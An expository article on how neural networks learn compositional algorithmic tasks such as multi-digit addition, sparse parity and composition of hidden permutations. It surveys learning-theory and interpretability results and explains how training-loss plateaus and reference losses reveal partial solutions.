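# How neural networks learn compositional algorithmic tasks, and what training loss reveals about the procedures learned

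## Composed tasks, training loss and learned procedures

A compositional algorithmic task requires combining the results of smaller computations to reach an exactly defined answer. The usual example is adding two long numbers, and another is applying a list of permutations in turn. Researchers train neural networks on such tasks to find out which of the smaller computations a network learns, in what order, and how the trained network computes the answer. Much of their evidence comes from the training loss, which measures the error in the network's predictions during training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) argues that arithmetic is useful to study because every problem has a checkable answer and a wrong digit often indicates which step failed.

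The school method for adding 457 + 368 starts with the rightmost column. 7 + 8 makes 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1. In the next column, 5 + 6 plus the carried 1 makes 12, so one writes 2 and carries 1 again. Finally, 4 + 3 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 825. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) splits the work in each column into subtasks. Base Add adds the two digits and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Make Carry checks whether the two digits sum to ten or more. Use Carry adds the 1 carried from the column to the right. The carry is an intermediate result, which one subtask produces and a later one needs.

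Columns that sum to exactly nine make addition harder than this suggests. In 555 + 448, only the last column produces a carry by itself. The other two sum to nine and pass the carry along, which gives 1003, so the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of both numbers. A person working from the right can handle one column at a time, but a language model usually writes from left to right and has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) gives an exact method for doing this. It labels a column 1 if its digits sum to ten or more, 0 if they sum to eight or less, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to nine. The last column is labelled 0 if it sums to nine, because no carry can reach it. Each U is then replaced with the nearest 0 or 1 to its right. For 555 + 448 the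 labels are U, U, 1, so both U's become 1. With random digits only one column in ten sums to nine, so long chains are rare, and Quirke and colleagues added extra ones to their training data.

### Several procedures for one sum

The researchers chose this division into subtasks, and a network need not divide the task the same way. A trained network's procedure is the sequence of computations it performs, and quite different procedures can produce the same sums.

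The crudest procedure is a lookup table with one entry for every question. Five-digit addition has 10 billion questions. Quirke and Barez trained their network on 1.8 million of them and it still predicted the answers to others well, which rules out a table of whole questions. The network could still use small tables inside its procedure, such as one that does Base Add by storing the answer for each of the hundred pairs of digits. The argument is weaker for shorter numbers. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) used three-digit sums with results below 1,000. There are only 500,500 of these, and the networks had enough parameters that they could plausibly have memorized them, so the evidence against a table has to come from questions held back from training.

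Kruthoff found that the two-layer networks use a procedure resembling the addition method taught in school. They add the digits in each column, determine which sums reach ten and where a carried 1 has to go, and add it. They do this for all columns in parallel instead of moving from right to left.

Large language models seem to do arithmetic differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined Llama3-8B, a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters, and found a large set of rules for special cases. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an operand within some interval. Each contributes a little, and 158 gets the highest score because enough of the rules favor it. Nikankin and colleagues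 call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a general algorithm and memorization.

Other work describes language models that combine several calculations to add numbers. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, with one estimating the sum and another working out its last digit exactly. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a model that computes a sum's remainders for several divisors at once, including 2, 5 and 10, and combines the remainders to get the answer.

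Quirke and Barez presented their subtasks as what any algorithm must do to add correctly. That claim looks too strong, at least for networks that get most sums right without being exact, and the later paper by Quirke and colleagues accepts that a network may implement a different valid algorithm. The comparison is also imperfect because Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it never receives the separate digit columns that a carry would move between. The small networks of Kruthoff and of Quirke and colleagues read one digit at a time and were trained only on arithmetic.

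### Training a network to predict digits

Most of these networks learn by next-token prediction. A token is one symbol of the input, which in the small arithmetic models is a single digit or a sign such as "+". The network receives the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. After "457+368=", a good network gives nearly all the probability to 8, the first digit of the answer, 825. After "457+368=8", it gives nearly all the probability to 2.

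The usual training loss is the cross-entropy. If the network gives the correct token probability p, the loss on that prediction is −ln p, and the training loss is the average over many predictions. A network with no information about which of ten digits comes next does best to give each a probability of 1/10, for a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 3.32 bits with logarithms to base 2. Narrowing the choice to two equally likely digits lowers the loss to ln 2 = 0.69 nats, and certainty about the right digit lowers it to zero. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 6.9 nats when the correct digit gets a probability of 0.001. Quirke and colleagues stopped training at losses around 0.00000002 nats.

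To interpret a loss value, we need to know which tokens were averaged. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the tokens of the question, so a perfect network's loss can approach zero. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) trains networks to add neighboring numbers in a random list and averages the loss over the entire sequence, including the list. Each number in the list is drawn at random from 16 values, so even a perfect network has an average loss of ln 16 ≈ 2.77 nats on those numbers, which keeps the average over the sequence above zero.

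Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters, which start at random values. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out which direction of change in each parameter would reduce it, and moves each parameter a little in that direction. Ordinary training scores only the predicted tokens, so a network learns to compute carries only if doing so, or a partial step toward doing so, reduces the error on the digits.

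The network in most of these studies is a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building large language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. A stack of layers then modifies these vectors. Each layer has two parts:

- Attention moves information between positions. For each position it computes weights over the positions it may look at, usually only the earlier ones, and combines information from them in those proportions.
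- A small feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each position separately.

Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector already present. If x is the vector at some position, attention turns it into x + Attention(x), and the MLP turns the result y into y + MLP(y). The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token. In addition problems, only attention can bring a digit of the first number together with the matching digit of the second, and the number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another at a single position. A long chain of carries can require many such steps, so it can reach this limit.

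A recurrent network reads the sequence one token at a time and updates a single state vector with the same function at each token. It therefore performs as many successive steps as there are tokens, but the state must hold everything the network will need later. If the network received the digits column by column from the right, it could store the carry in one bit of state. Digit order also matters for transformers. Naidu and colleagues present binary numbers with the lowest digit first, which makes each carry available before the digit that depends on it. Quirke and colleagues keep the ordinary order, which leaves the problem of long carry chains.

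Training regimes differ in whether they reuse examples. In online training, every step uses fresh examples. Gopalani and Hu drew 256 new sequences at each step. The network had not seen these sequences before, so its training loss practically equaled its test loss. Kruthoff instead made 1,000 passes over a fixed set, which lets a network lower its training loss by memorizing the examples.

Repeated training on a fixed set can lead to grokking, in which a network reaches near-perfect accuracy on held-out examples long after it has done so on the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported this for small algorithmic datasets. A plateau in online training, a stretch in which the loss hardly changes, also ends in a sudden improvement, so the two can look similar on a graph. But in grokking the training loss is already low while the network still fails on held-out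 examples, whereas during an online plateau the training and held-out losses are stuck at the same level and later fall together. Naidu and colleagues point out that the networks in their experiments do not move from memorization to generalization, because they never see an example twice. A sudden drop in loss on a fixed training set is not always grokking. Kruthoff's one-layer networks improved abruptly when their attention patterns changed, and Kruthoff calls this a non-grokking transition.

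### From the loss curve to the procedure

A loss curve shows when a network's predictions improve and by how much, and researchers use this to infer which subtask the network has just learned. For addition problems, Quirke and Barez reason that each subtask, once learned, should lower the loss by its own predictable amount. Base Add should lower it a lot because every column needs it, while the subtask of passing a carry along should lower it little because few columns require it. Subtasks that depend on others should also be learned later. The height of a plateau can also serve as evidence if researchers calculate in advance the loss of a partial solution, meaning a rule that gets part of the answer right or narrows it down. Separate loss curves for individual digits or kinds of question can provide evidence too.

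Inferring what a network has learned from its training loss can fail in two ways. A network with a loss of ln 5 = 1.61 nats on a digit could have learned to tell only whether the digit is odd or even, or only whether it is below five. A network may also be learning while its loss curve is flat, since Naidu and colleagues could read carries from the internal activations of networks whose loss had barely moved.

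High accuracy at the end of training can rule out some procedures without any analysis of the loss, but which ones it rules out depends on the test questions. Quirke and colleagues report that the one-layer network of Quirke and Barez got 99% of sums right but answered 555 + 446 with 901 instead of 1001. The network had learned most of the procedure for carrying, but not the part that handles chains of carries so rare that errors on them barely lower average accuracy.

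Even perfect accuracy on every possible question does not determine which procedure a network has learned, because different procedures can give the same answers. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied addition modulo 59, which keeps only the remainder after division by 59 and has 3,481 possible questions. Their networks place the numbers around a circle, with number a at the angle wa for some fixed w. The procedure they call the Clock adds the two angles, as one adds hours on a clock. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. The direction of the midpoint gives the sum, but its distance from the center is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks towards zero when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other. The score that a Pizza network gives to the right answer should therefore vary with the difference between the numbers, unlike a Clock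 network's. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an index between 0 and 1 that is lower when the difference matters more. The index was 0.17 for a transformer with constant attention weights and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention, and they concluded that the first had learned the Pizza and the second the Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this and argue that the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network run the same algorithm. They took trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at all first-layer neurons with the same w together, before the neurons' nonlinearity. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the points formed the disc that results from adding the two vectors. The earlier conclusion rested largely on output scores and their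 gradients, and the later one on the geometry of hidden activations, so the disagreement, which does not depend on test accuracy, is partly about how much two computations can differ and still count as one procedure.

Asking the network how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to identify its procedure either. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1. People explain addition this way in the text Claude learned from, but the explanation does not match the parallel paths found inside the model.

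Researchers therefore use other evidence alongside the loss curve. They draw on theory about what gradient descent can learn, run training experiments that vary one subtask at a time, and observe language models during pretraining. They also look inside networks, using linear probes to read intermediate results from activations, ablations to see which answers get worse when parts are removed, and step-by-step reverse engineering.

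## Theory of which compositions gradient descent can learn

A network that adds numbers can lower its loss by learning Base Add alone, which gives the right digit whenever there is no incoming carry. In other tasks, learning some of the parts doesn't improve the answer until the network has learned all of them. Such a task can take far more training than any of its parts, even when the network has ample capacity to compute it. Several theorems explain what causes this difficulty and what removes it. Each applies to a particular learner, data distribution and training method, usually simpler than those in ordinary training.

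### Why parity gives almost no gradient

In sparse parity, the input is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of ones at a few positions is odd. The learner is not given these positions. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the label is the product of the bits at those positions, such as x₁x₂x₃ when there are three.

Suppose x₁ is +1. The other two relevant bits have four equally likely settings, of which two make the label x₁x₂x₃ equal to +1 and two make it −1. The same holds when x₁ is −1, so x₁ alone gives no information about the label. Knowing both x₁ and x₂ doesn't help either, because x₃ then decides the label and is +1 half the time. The average of the label times x₁ equals the average of x₂x₃, which is zero, and the average of the label times x₁x₂ equals the average of x₃, which is also zero. Only the full product correlates with the label, so a predictor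 that uses two of the three relevant bits does no better than one that uses none. With 100 bits, there are 161,700 possible triples.

A neural network gets a weak signal about which bits are relevant from its first gradients, without testing triples one at a time. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where σ is a smooth nonlinear function and the weights start as random numbers of size about 1/√d. While the network's output is near zero, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to the average of label × x₁ × σ′, where σ′ is the slope of σ at the neuron's input. Because the label is x₁x₂x₃ and x₁² = 1, label × x₁ equals x₂x₃. The gradient therefore depends on the correlation between σ′ and x₂x₃, which is of order w₂w₃, or 1/d. For an irrelevant bit such as x₇, the product is x₁x₂x₃x₇ and the gradient is of order 1/d². With 100 bits, and ignoring constants, the signal is 0.01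 for relevant weights and 0.0001 for irrelevant ones.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, give the size of the gradient signal for a product of k bits among d. It is of order d^(−(k−1)/2) on the relevant weights and smaller by a factor of d on the others. For ten relevant bits among 100, the signal on the relevant weights is about 10⁻⁹. A gradient estimated from n examples has a random error of order 1/√n, so detecting the signal takes roughly dᵏ⁻¹ examples. With d = 100, that is 10,000 examples for three relevant bits and 10¹⁸ for ten.

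### Targets in which each part reveals the next

Now let the target be x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which the network has to predict with small squared error. The term x₁ gives w₁ a gradient of order 1, so w₁ grows quickly. The term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, which was about 0.1 at the start (for 100 bits) and is now of order 1. Once w₂ has grown too, x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a gradient proportional to w₁w₂, which has risen from about 0.01 to order 1, so learning the shorter terms has made the three-bit product easier to learn.

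Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, called such targets staircases. They trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30-bit strings: the product of the first ten bits, and the ten-step staircase that ends in this product. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length, but learned nothing of the product alone. They also proved that a network can learn a target in time polynomial in the number of bits and terms if every term of two or more bits contains another term with exactly one bit fewer. The proof requires neurons that square their input and are trained one at a time, layer by layer, so it does not establish that ordinary training of all the weights at once would succeed.

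The 2023 paper extends the idea to staircases with missing steps. One orders the terms of the target so that each adds as few new bits as possible, and the largest number of bits that has to be added at once is the target's leap. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that online training takes about d^(L−1) steps for a leap L of two or more, and about d steps for a leap of one. Six relevant bits give these cases:

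| Target | Leap | Training steps, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 6 | d⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 3 | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | 1 | d |

With 100 bits, adding the three-bit term lowers the estimate from 10¹⁰ steps to 10⁴. The term helps a network because the network can change its features during training. It does not help methods that fit a weighted sum of fixed features, such as kernel methods, which need on the order of d⁶ examples for all three targets.

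Abbe and colleagues prove a narrower result than the conjecture. Their proof assumes Gaussian inputs instead of bits, a two-layer network, and terms that are nested products of a restricted form. Training adjusts the first layer while clipping its weights, then fits the output layer. The number of relevant inputs stays fixed as d grows. In simulation, they dropped the clipping and trained both layers together on bits, and the network still learned terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits one after another. This supports the conjecture for small fully connected networks but is weak evidence about transformers, which minimize cross-entropy and share weights across positions.

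Staircases also differ from many algorithmic tasks in that the target includes the shorter products as terms. In a parity task, the label is only the final product, so the shorter products have to come from another source.

### Composing hidden permutations

The statistical-query model extends the argument about weak signals beyond parity. A learner in this model chooses a function of the input and the label and receives only the average of that function over the data, accurate to within a tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent roughly fits this description, since each entry of a gradient is an average over examples, and n examples determine it to within about 1/√n. A lower bound for statistical-query learners therefore suggests one for gradient descent on any architecture. The bound does not apply to methods that use individual examples, such as Gaussian elimination,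 which solves noise-free parity from roughly d examples by treating each as a linear equation.

Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, apply the model to a task they call k-fold composition. The input contains a starting number between 1 and N and k permutations σ₁, …, σₖ of these numbers. Another k permutations, π₁, …, πₖ, are hidden. They never appear in the input and stay the same throughout training. The answer is the result of applying π₁, σ₁, π₂, σ₂ and so on, in that order, to the starting number. For example, if k = 2, the starting number is 2, π₁ sends 2 to 4, σ₁ sends 4 to 1, π₂ sends 1 to 3 and σ₂ sends 3 to 2, then the answer is 2. Wang and colleagues compare this to reading that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, then working out when John plays. The reader has to supply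 the link from quarterback to football.

A transformer can perform the task with log₂k + 1 layers, or five for k = 16. The first layer joins each hidden permutation to the input permutation after it, for every possible starting number. The second joins neighboring results into two-step results, the third makes four-step results, and each later layer doubles the length. At every position, attention finds where the first half of the path ends and copies the result of the second half from there.

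Learning this from k-fold questions alone is much harder. Suppose two candidate sets of hidden permutations disagree at every number in every step. Because the input permutations are random, the resulting functions still agree on almost exactly 1/N of inputs, the rate expected by chance. The difference from 1/N shrinks by a factor of N − 1 with each further step, and is about 0.00001 for N = 5 and k = 8. A learner that measures averages can therefore hardly tell how close a candidate is to the truth. Wang and colleagues prove that any statistical-query learner needs either at least N^(ck) queries or a tolerance τ as fine as N^(−ck), for some constant c > 0. Averages over n examples give a τ near 1/√n, so either the running time or the number of examples must grow exponentially with k, although about kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the function.

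The barrier no longer applies if the training data also include shorter compositions. In a one-step question about number j at step i, the answer is σᵢ(πᵢ(j)). This answer is always at entry πᵢ(j) in the input's list of σᵢ values, while its position in the other permutations varies at random. Averaging over examples therefore singles out this entry, and one gradient step is enough to direct the first layer's attention to it. Two-step questions then let the second layer learn to combine one-step results, and so on.

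Wang and colleagues prove that two arrangements of the data work:

- In a curriculum, training goes through questions of length 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k, one length per stage. The questions start at any of the k steps, so the learner meets all the hidden permutations from the first stage on.
- In a mixture, all these lengths appear together from the beginning. While a layer spreads its attention evenly over all positions, its output carries no usable signal and the gradients of the layers above it are close to zero. The layers therefore learn in order, without a schedule.

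Both theorems require on the order of k⁴N⁶ examples. This is polynomial in k, but for k = 16 and N = 5 it is about a billion, ignoring constant factors. It is an upper bound, so training may need fewer.

The guarantee holds for a simplified transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. Wang and colleagues also set the value matrices, which determine what attention copies, to the pattern that the solution requires. These matrices contain no information about the hidden permutations, but they send each layer's result to where the next layer needs it. Gradient descent has to learn only where attention points and how to read out the answer, and it does so in a few very large steps. In an ordinary transformer it also has to learn the value matrices, and their gradient is zero at the all-zero starting point. The theorems show that easy examples can remove an exponential barrier, but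 they do not establish that a standard transformer will find the doubling procedure. One that Wang and colleagues trained on four-fold composition did learn it with shorter questions mixed in, and failed without them. The lower bound is also limited, because it describes growth with k under uniformly random permutations and does not show how hard a particular small task is.

### Labels for the intermediate results

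One can also put the intermediate results of the hard question into its training example, instead of adding easier questions. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) analyzes this for a version of parity in which half of the d bits are relevant. The training sequences contain the input bits, then the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the answer. With eight input bits, four of them relevant, the network has to predict the parity of the first two relevant bits, the parity of the other two, and the parity of these two results.

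Every prediction now depends on only two earlier symbols. The parity of two bits is still uncorrelated with either bit, but 100 symbols form only 4,950 pairs, compared with about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 positions out of 100. Training uses teacher forcing, which means the network receives the correct earlier results as input even if it would have got them wrong. After training, it has to use its own earlier results. Wies and colleagues show that this reduces accuracy only slightly, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps.

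They prove that a recurrent network trained in this way can reach any desired accuracy with a number of updates polynomial in d. Without the intermediate labels, the network's error rate stays near one half unless the number of updates is exponential in d. They extend the positive result to every function computable in polynomial time, using the output of each logic gate in a suitable circuit as an intermediate label.

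The proof uses a very wide network in which only the recurrent weights are trained and the input and output weights keep their random starting values. The impossibility result for parity covers gradient descent on the full average loss. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from one or a few examples, because earlier work found special starting weights from which it learns parities. The positive result assumes that someone knows the intermediate results and can write them down. The trained network also writes them out before it answers, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a network that must answer immediately, as most of the small addition networks do.

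Written steps may also help a learner reuse subtasks in new combinations. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks of T steps with D possible subtasks at each step, which makes Dᵀ tasks. With T = 5 and D = 10 there are 100,000 tasks, and by the paper's theorem it is enough to train on about 85 random ones and then see a few demonstrations of each new task. The theorem shows that these data are sufficient in principle, but it does not show that gradient descent would learn the tasks from them, because the learner in the proof picks the most likely subtask from a finite list at each step and has unlimited examples of every training task.

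### Rewards for the final answer alone

Large language models often learn to reason from a weaker signal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its steps, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. Because wrong steps can also lead to a correct answer, this training may not teach the model the right ones. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) gives a condition under which the model does learn the right steps.

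In this model, the learner already has a finite set of subtasks and has to learn which one to apply at each step. Each choice has a task-advantage ratio ρ, which is the probability of a correct final answer if the learner makes that choice at that step, divided by the probability if it does not. The average update to a choice's score is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, so training favors the choice when ρ is above 1 and suppresses it when ρ is below 1, whether or not it belongs to the intended procedure.

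If the right choice has a ratio of at least 1 + α at every step and every wrong choice has a ratio below 1, training finds the right sequence. This condition must hold for the starting model and for every model at least as likely to make the right choices. The bound on the number of updates grows with 1 + 1/α and with the square of the number of steps, apart from a logarithmic factor.

For parity, α is tiny. Suppose the learner decides whether to include each of three bits in the product, starting with even odds. If it decides correctly on one bit, there is a 1/4 chance that the other two decisions are also correct, which guarantees the right answer. Otherwise the answer is right half the time. The probability of success is therefore 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = 5/8, compared with 1/2 after a wrong decision, so ρ = 5/4 and α = 1/4. In general α = 1/2^(d−1), which for 30 bits is about 0.000000002. The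 ratio is much larger if the model can sometimes recover from mistakes. If each wrong step halves the chance of success, the right choice has a ratio of at least 2 however long the solution is. Barzilai and colleagues think this case resembles the reasoning problems of language models more closely than parity does. That seems plausible, but they assume it in the theorem and do not measure it.

They also construct a task in which the starting model determines the outcome. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. The checker accepts 1, 1 after either prompt and 2, 2 only after the prompt 1. Always writing 1 therefore succeeds every time, and always writing 2 succeeds half the time. If p is the probability of writing 1, then starting with 1 leads to success with probability p, and starting with 2 with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with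 1 is more likely to succeed only when p is above 1/3. A model whose p starts below 1/3 ends up always writing 2, with a success rate of one half, even though always writing 1 is just as easy to represent.

These results don't explain how a network learns the subtasks, because Barzilai and colleagues provide them ready-made and give every step its own parameters. They also sample attempts until one succeeds and train only on the successful one. The number of updates therefore excludes the computation used on failed attempts, which could be most of the total when success is rare.

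### Why learning can go in stages

The leap results predict a loss curve with flat stretches separated by sudden drops, with one drop for each group of new bits. For a single product, Abbe and colleagues divide training into a search, during which the weights slowly align with the relevant inputs and the loss hardly changes, followed by a fast fit. Most of the alignment happens late. They prove that if first-layer training is cut short by a factor that grows only as a power of log d, no output layer can make useful predictions from a small network's features.

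*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) gives a more general account that does not depend on parity. It is based on saddle points, which are parameter settings where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Near a saddle point the gradient is small, so gradient descent moves slowly and the loss plateaus.

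Some saddles in large networks correspond to the best solutions of smaller ones. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has the best possible parameters for its size, and we add a second neuron. If the new neuron's weights and output are zero, the larger network computes the same function as before and its gradient is still zero. The same is true if the new neuron has the same input weights as the old one and the old output weight is split between them. The one-neuron solution is then a stationary point of the two-neuron network, and usually a saddle, because the loss could be lower if the second neuron computed something different. Zhang and colleagues prove that such points exist for hidden neurons, convolutional kernels and attention heads, in networks of any depth.

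They also show that a large network can keep behaving like a small one while it learns. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, and in many architectures a neuron with zero weights stays at zero. Real networks start from small random weights and satisfy these conditions only approximately, but they stay close to them because some parts of the network grow much faster than others.

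In linear networks, all neurons first learn the strongest pattern in the data together. In networks whose units respond quadratically to their own weights, which include a simplified form of attention, the unit with the largest starting weights outgrows the others. The equation dv/dt = v², whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t), shows this effect. If two weights start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the larger reaches 1 at time 999, when the other is still below 0.01. The network therefore approaches the best solution available to a single unit, stays near it while the next unit grows, and then moves towards the best solution with two units.

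Zhang and colleagues confirmed this account's predictions about plateaus in simulations. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus. Extra attention heads also shorten them, because they bring the largest starting values closer together, but extra neurons in a linear network make little difference. However, networks with tanh neurons probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general, and neither do networks with large random starting weights.

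Zhang and colleagues' analysis of the movement between saddles is partly heuristic. It covers two-layer networks with linear or quadratic units, trained on a fixed dataset with infinitely small learning steps. For deeper networks, they offer simulations and a conjecture. They measure simplicity by the number of units, not subtasks, so one more attention head need not mean another step of an algorithm, such as a carry. They also leave open whether other kinds of saddles exist. If none do, then at every plateau the network computes a function that a narrower network could compute, but knowing this would not identify the function.

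## What a loss plateau says about a partial solution

To interpret the height of a plateau, researchers list candidate partial solutions and calculate the loss a network would reach using each one alone. They compare these losses with the plateau and then check which tokens the network predicts correctly, because different solutions can have the same loss.

### Calculating a reference loss

A partial solution gives the network some information about the answer but doesn't determine it. The loss is lowest when the network assigns each remaining answer the probability with which it occurs. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, the average loss is −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), which is the entropy of the answer given that information. A network that uses the same partial solution but assigns other probabilities has a higher loss.

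For the sum of two numbers with random digits, a network with no information about the tens digit has a loss of 2.30 nats on that digit. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 sum to ten or more, so a carry arrives from the units column with probability 0.45. If the tens digits are 5 and 6, the tens digit of the sum is 1 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.45. For a network that has learned Base Add but can't tell whether a carry arrives, the reference loss is therefore −0.55 ln 0.55 − 0.45 ln 0.45 = 0.69 nats.

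If the loss on the tens digit levels off at 0.69, the next step is to check which questions the network gets wrong. A network that has learned only Base Add does best by guessing that no carry arrives. Its top choice should therefore be right on every question without an incoming carry and wrong on every question with one, for an accuracy of 55%. A network with the same loss but a different pattern of errors is using a different procedure.

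The loss on the hundreds digit can plateau at one more level. Base Add alone again gives 0.69 nats, because a carry arrives about half the time. A network that also uses the tens column can determine the carry unless that column sums to exactly nine, which happens one time in ten, so its loss is about 0.07 nats. In longer numbers, each further column the network uses divides the remaining loss by about ten. On a graph that starts at 2.30 nats, a plateau at 0.007 looks like zero, but a network at that plateau still gets long chains of carries wrong.

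### Which subtasks lower the loss

Learning the carry lowers the loss by 0.69 nats only if the network has already learned Base Add. For a network that can detect an incoming 1 but can't add the column's own digits, all ten answers remain equally likely and the loss stays at 2.30 nats.

A simpler example has two random bits, each of which could be the result of a hard subtask. The answer is their NAND, which is 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. A network that has computed neither bit should predict 1 with probability 3/4, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it has computed one of them, half the time that bit is 0, so the answer is 1 and the loss is zero. The other half of the time, the answer depends on the unknown bit and the loss is 1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits.

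XOR is 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1. Knowing only one of them leaves the answer equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss is 1 bit, the same as when neither is known. The table gives these reference losses in bits, and those for the tens digit, where the first subtask is Base Add and the second is the carry.

| Answer | Neither subtask | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
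| NAND | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit | 3.32 | 0.99 | 3.32 | 0 |

Whether learning a subtask lowers the loss therefore depends on the function that combines it with the others, regardless of how hard the subtask is. With NAND, learning either subtask alone lowers the loss, which can plateau at half a bit, as it does for the networks trained on hierarchical parity in the next section. With XOR, learning only one subtask leaves the loss at 1 bit, so a network on that plateau may have learned one subtask or none.

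How much a partial solution lowers the loss also depends on the number base. In binary, a column's answer is the XOR of its two digits and the incoming carry. Far from the right-hand end, a carry arrives about half the time, so Base Add alone removes almost none of the loss, leaving it close to 1 bit. In decimal, it removes 70%. A network adding binary numbers can therefore learn most of what it needs while its loss stays flat. This is consistent with Naidu and colleagues, who found carries in such networks before the loss fell.

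### The moving-window sum

In Gopalani and Hu's moving-window sum task, the input is 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, followed by a separator. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighboring input numbers modulo 17. If the input starts 5, 14, 9, the output starts 5, 2, 6.

Addition modulo 17 combines its two summands much as XOR does. When neither summand is known, the 17 possible sums are almost equally likely and the loss is about 2.83 nats. Knowing one summand rules out only one answer, because the other summand is never 0. The remaining 16 answers are equally likely, so the loss falls only to ln 16 = 2.77 nats. Accuracy doesn't improve, since the best guess is right one time in 16 in both cases.

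The training loss also includes the unpredictable input numbers. Averaging over the 32 tokens after the first number gives these reference losses:

| What the network can do | Loss on each later sum (nats) | Average over the sequence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Predict only which numbers are possible | 2.83 | 2.71 |
| Also copy the first number | 2.83 | 2.63 |
| Also use one summand of each pair | 2.77 | 2.60 |
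| Solve the task | 0 | 1.30 |

Almost all of the improvement comes in the last step. The three higher levels would be hard to tell apart on a noisy curve, so Gopalani and Hu measured accuracy token by token. During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but did poorly on the sums.

They found a plateau, though sometimes a very short one, in six other tasks:

- In prefix sums, where each output is the total so far modulo 17, the network again got only the first output right, which is a copy of the first number.
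- Asked to rearrange a list in a given order, it produced the right numbers in the wrong order.
- When adding numbers of up to four digits, it got the final carry right, which is the leading 0 or 1 of the sum.
- Asked to count how often each number occurs in a list, it wrote the same token almost everywhere.
- In copying and reversing a list, the plateau was too brief for a comparable partial solution, although the outputs were repetitive.

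The addition result is surprising because the final carry can depend on every column and, with the outputs in reverse order, was the last token the network had to write. Reference losses may explain it. If the digits are random, the final carry is 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, so predicting it without using the input gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Knowing the leading digit of one of the two numbers lowers this to about 0.50 nats, since a carry is likely when that digit is 9 and unlikely when it is 0. No single input digit gives any information about the other digits of the sum.

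Copying is also a partial solution in earlier work on matrix completion, the task of filling in the hidden entries of a matrix. According to *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, 2024), the network first copies its input without filling in the hidden entries, and later switches to predicting them.

### Repetition and attention during the plateau

The network's wrong answers often repeated the same token. Gopalani and Hu counted how often an output token equals the next one. In correct answers to the moving-window sum, this happens about 6% of the time. In the network's answers, the share was small before training, rose to about 80% within 50 steps, and fell as the network learned the task.

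They also compared the network's hidden states, the vectors from which it predicts each token. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Average similarity rose to about 0.95 early in training, excluding the first output, which the network predicted correctly. This largely explains the repetition, because the final layer converts nearly parallel vectors into nearly the same probabilities, making the same token the most probable at each position. The similarity arose in the attention layer, since the vectors entering that layer were not nearly parallel.

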